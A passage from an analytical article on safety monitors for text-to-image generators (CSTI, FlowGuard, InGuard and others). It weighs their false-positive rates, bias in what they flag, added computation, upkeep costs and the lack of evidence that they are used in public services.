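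The disturbance rate also leaves out risky prompts that would have produced safe images. For example, the unguarded model might produce an acceptable image from a prompt for a stabbing without blood. If InGuard blocks or changes that image, the rate doesn't rise.

Such cases may be common. In the same tests, a classifier of the kind InGuard uses flagged 35% to 47% of the prompts whose unguarded pictures were safe, though most flags on Z-Image-Turbo, for example, need not lead to a refusal. *InGuard* also lists a disturbance rate of 5.5% to 9.4% for the latent detector alone, which is higher than the rate for the whole system. Adding stages should not cut disturbance on the same requests by more than half, so the two rates probably cover different sets of requests, and the higher one may include these risky prompts.

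### Who gets the false alarms?

A monitor with a low overall false-positive rate can still stop a large share of the harmless requests from a small group of users. Suppose 2% of a service's harmless requests are for medical illustrations. If a monitor stops half of those and 2% of all the others, its overall false-positive rate is about 3%.

The published results are not detailed enough to show a pattern like this. Li and colleagues give one OVERT rate for each detector and generator, with no breakdown by subject. *InGuard* uses prompts in English and Chinese but doesn't report a separate disturbance rate for each language. Neither compares false alarms by the sex, age or skin colour of the people in the pictures.

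FlowGuard's training data give a reason to check whether it flags ordinary pictures of female couples or burn survivors. One unsafe example that Yang and colleagues publish is a list of suggestive scenes that includes two women embracing and kissing. Another describes a muscular man covered in scars and burns, along with words such as "horror" and "morbid". A classifier trained on many examples like these could learn to flag harmless pictures of such people. Two prompts can't show that FlowGuard does this, and the harmless half of its training data may contain enough similar pictures to prevent it.

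Even a monitor that made no mistakes could refuse some prompts more often than others that are equally harmless. In the test by Schramowski and colleagues, the phrase "[country] body" produced nudity about twice as often for Japan as on average, so a perfect nudity monitor would refuse the prompt for Japan about twice as often too. Each refusal would correctly detect nudity, but the user would lose the image because of a bias in the generator's training data. A constraint might serve that user better if it produced a clothed person without the artefacts that strong steering can cause.

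### Computation saved on stopped runs

CSTI either stops a run or lets it continue after step 15 of 50, so a stopped run skips 70% of the denoising steps. Li and colleagues measured the time this saves on one consumer graphics card.

| Generator | Full run | Stopped run | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 2.7 s | 0.8 s | 71% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2.4 s | 0.7 s | 70% |
| SDXL | 6.6 s | 1.9 s | 72% |
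| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 21.2 s | 8.2 s | 61% |
| Z-Image | 62.4 s | 23.5 s | 62% |

The saving is smaller on the last two models, perhaps because work done before the first step, such as encoding the prompt, takes up more of the run.

Stopping unsafe runs early saves a service little computing time overall. On SDXL, a million full runs take about 1,830 hours. Stopping the 950 unsafe runs from the opening example saves about 1.25 of those hours, or 0.07%. Stopping the 49,950 runs flagged by mistake saves another 66 hours, but it refuses people who would have received acceptable pictures, and many of them will presumably try again.

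Stopping a run early can also reduce memory use. On SDXL, peak memory fell from 18.5 to 7.1 GiB, presumably because the run ended before the decoder turned the latent into pixels. Peak memory did not fall on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium or Z-Image. Even on SDXL, an operator needs enough memory to complete the runs that the monitor accepts.

*InGuard* reports skipping at least half of the denoising steps when it stops a run, but cautions that this is a step count rather than a measured time saving. The count excludes text encoding, the detector's own computation, the adjustment of the embeddings and the final decoding.

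### Computation added to every run

The monitor has to examine every run that reaches its checkpoint, including the vast majority that it accepts. Stopping unsafe SDXL runs saves 1.25 hours across the million requests, or 4.5 milliseconds per request. A monitor that adds more than this to each run uses more computation than it saves.

CSTI should add little computation, because it summarises activations that classifier-free guidance has already produced and then applies a linear formula. Monitoring a full run raised peak memory by at most 0.01 GiB in the tests. But Li and colleagues don't report how much time CSTI adds to an accepted run, so it's unclear whether it would meet the 4.5-millisecond limit.

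Liu and colleagues timed the separate parts of Wukong on SDXL. The classifier takes about 0.9 times as long as one denoising step, if their U-Net timings refer to a single step, as they appear to. If so, one check adds about 1.6% to the time of a 50-step run, and stopping at step 10 saves about three quarters of the run's time. The service would have to stop about 2% of all requests to save as much time as the checks add. If only 0.1% of requests are unsafe, it could stop that many only by blocking safe requests too.

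FlowGuard's main efficiency claim is that it can make the rough previews its classifier examines during generation quickly and with little memory. Yang and colleagues report that their linear decoder reduced the time needed to make previews from 8.1 seconds to 0.2 seconds. With batches of 50, it used less than 500 MiB of graphics memory, while the generator's own decoder used over 28,000 MiB.

However, this comparison is with full decoding, not with running no monitor. The 8.1 seconds is also hard to interpret. Yang and colleagues measured memory on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and if the timing comes from the same model, it is more than three times as long as a complete run in Li and colleagues' tests. It may cover many intermediate previews or several images. The saving from decoding one preview could therefore be much smaller than 7.9 seconds, and running a classifier on the preview adds computation.

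How much computation a monitor adds also depends on whether it replaces a conventional filter, which has to process every finished image. In *InGuard*, the latent detector and the conventional image filter use the same kind of network, so swapping one for the other should change the computation for an accepted request very little. The latent detector's average F1 score was between 0.3 and 1.7 percentage points lower than the image filter's. An operator who doesn't want to accept that loss would have to run both.

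### What constraints add

A constraint always finishes the picture, so it can't save computation by stopping early. Its overhead depends mostly on how many times it runs the network. Safe Latent Diffusion adds a third noise prediction at each step to the two that classifier-free guidance already makes, which increases the denoising work by up to 50%. At the medium setting, it doesn't start to act until after the first 10 of 50 steps. If the code skips the third prediction during those 10 steps, the increase is 40%.

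The overhead is larger on a generator with guidance built in, which normally makes one prediction per step. The same method needs three, which roughly triples the denoising work. Introspective Attention Modulation runs the network a second time with its corrected attention maps, so it should at least double the time. Adding a fixed steering vector takes very little computation by comparison, and *Concept Steerers* changes the prompt's embedding once, before denoising begins. These are estimates from the designs, and real times would also depend on the hardware and on how well the code groups calculations.

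An operator can reduce the average added computation by applying the constraint only to requests that a monitor or prompt classifier has flagged. If the monitor from the opening example flags 5.1% of requests and the constraint adds 50% to the computation for each, the average increase is about 2.5%. The 49,950 people who would otherwise have been refused receive an image, though it may not fully match their request.

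InGuard takes this approach when it adjusts the embeddings. To find the words responsible for the risk, it replaces each word or word fragment in turn and encodes the whole prompt again. A prompt with 30 words or fragments therefore needs 30 extra encodings, and FLUX.2-klein's text encoder has about eight billion parameters. The code can encode many of the altered prompts together, but *InGuard* doesn't report how long this takes.

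### The cost of upkeep

An operator may need to prepare another detector for each new generator or harm. Yang and colleagues point out that a service may offer several generators and replace them often. If each generator has its own monitor, the operator has to repeat the training and may enforce different rules on different models. FlowGuard's shared classifier avoids much of this, but using a single cut-off for every generator would produce very different false-positive rates between them.

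CSTI needs a separate detector for every combination of generator and harm, but each one takes little compute to prepare. Li and colleagues used 600 runs to train and calibrate a detector. These runs can stop at step 15, so they would take about seven minutes on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and about four hours on Z-Image. Covering seven harms on five generators would require 35 detectors, though a developer might be able to reuse some of the harmless examples.

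People would then do most of the work. They would have to choose good examples for each harm, find the right layer in each new generator, and check that the false-positive rate is acceptable on the service's own traffic. An update to the generator's weights can shift the activations even if the architecture stays the same, so the operator would have to retest the detectors after every update.

InGuard takes more work to maintain because its latent detector is trained on up to 50,000 generation runs per model, and another model has to label the resulting images. *InGuard* emphasises that the system adds only about 100 million parameters to a generator, compared with 371 million for the conventional filters. This advantage holds for an operator with one generator, but covering all five in the study takes separate InGuard classifiers totalling about 486 million parameters. The conventional prompt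 filter works with any generator, so the conventional total would stay at 371 million if one image filter could also serve all five.

An operator can switch off a monitor for particular users, which gives it a practical advantage over a weight edit. Liu and colleagues give the example of a service that allows explicit images for some subscribers but not others. Both groups could share one generator, while a developer who had edited the weights to remove explicit content would need to maintain a second model.

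### Company research and documented use

The papers on CSTI, FlowGuard and InGuard describe experiments, not use in a public service. The first two come mainly from universities. Yang and colleagues explain how to deploy FlowGuard and call it viable in practice, but their evidence comes from a prepared set of prompts and images. None of the papers reports how often a detector blocked real customers' requests or how many of them complained.

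InGuard has the closest ties to industry, because an Alibaba team developed it and Alibaba also develops two of the generators in the study, Qwen-Image and Z-Image. Internal use at Alibaba is therefore plausible, but these ties are not evidence of it. In *InGuard*, "deployed" steps and configurations are the settings chosen for tests on openly available models.

The same paper describes classifiers that check finished images as widely deployed, citing Stable Diffusion's built-in safety checker as an example. Prompt filters and finished-image filters are therefore the documented standard that internal monitors would have to improve on or replace.

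A commercial service could already be running an internal monitor without mentioning it in a research paper. Outsiders would find this hard to detect, because a refusal message looks the same whichever safeguard triggered it. The time before the refusal might be a clue, since a prompt filter can block a request almost at once, while a finished-image filter has to wait until the image is generated. But queues and network delays would blur the difference, so reliable evidence would have to come from the company or from an auditor with access to its systems.
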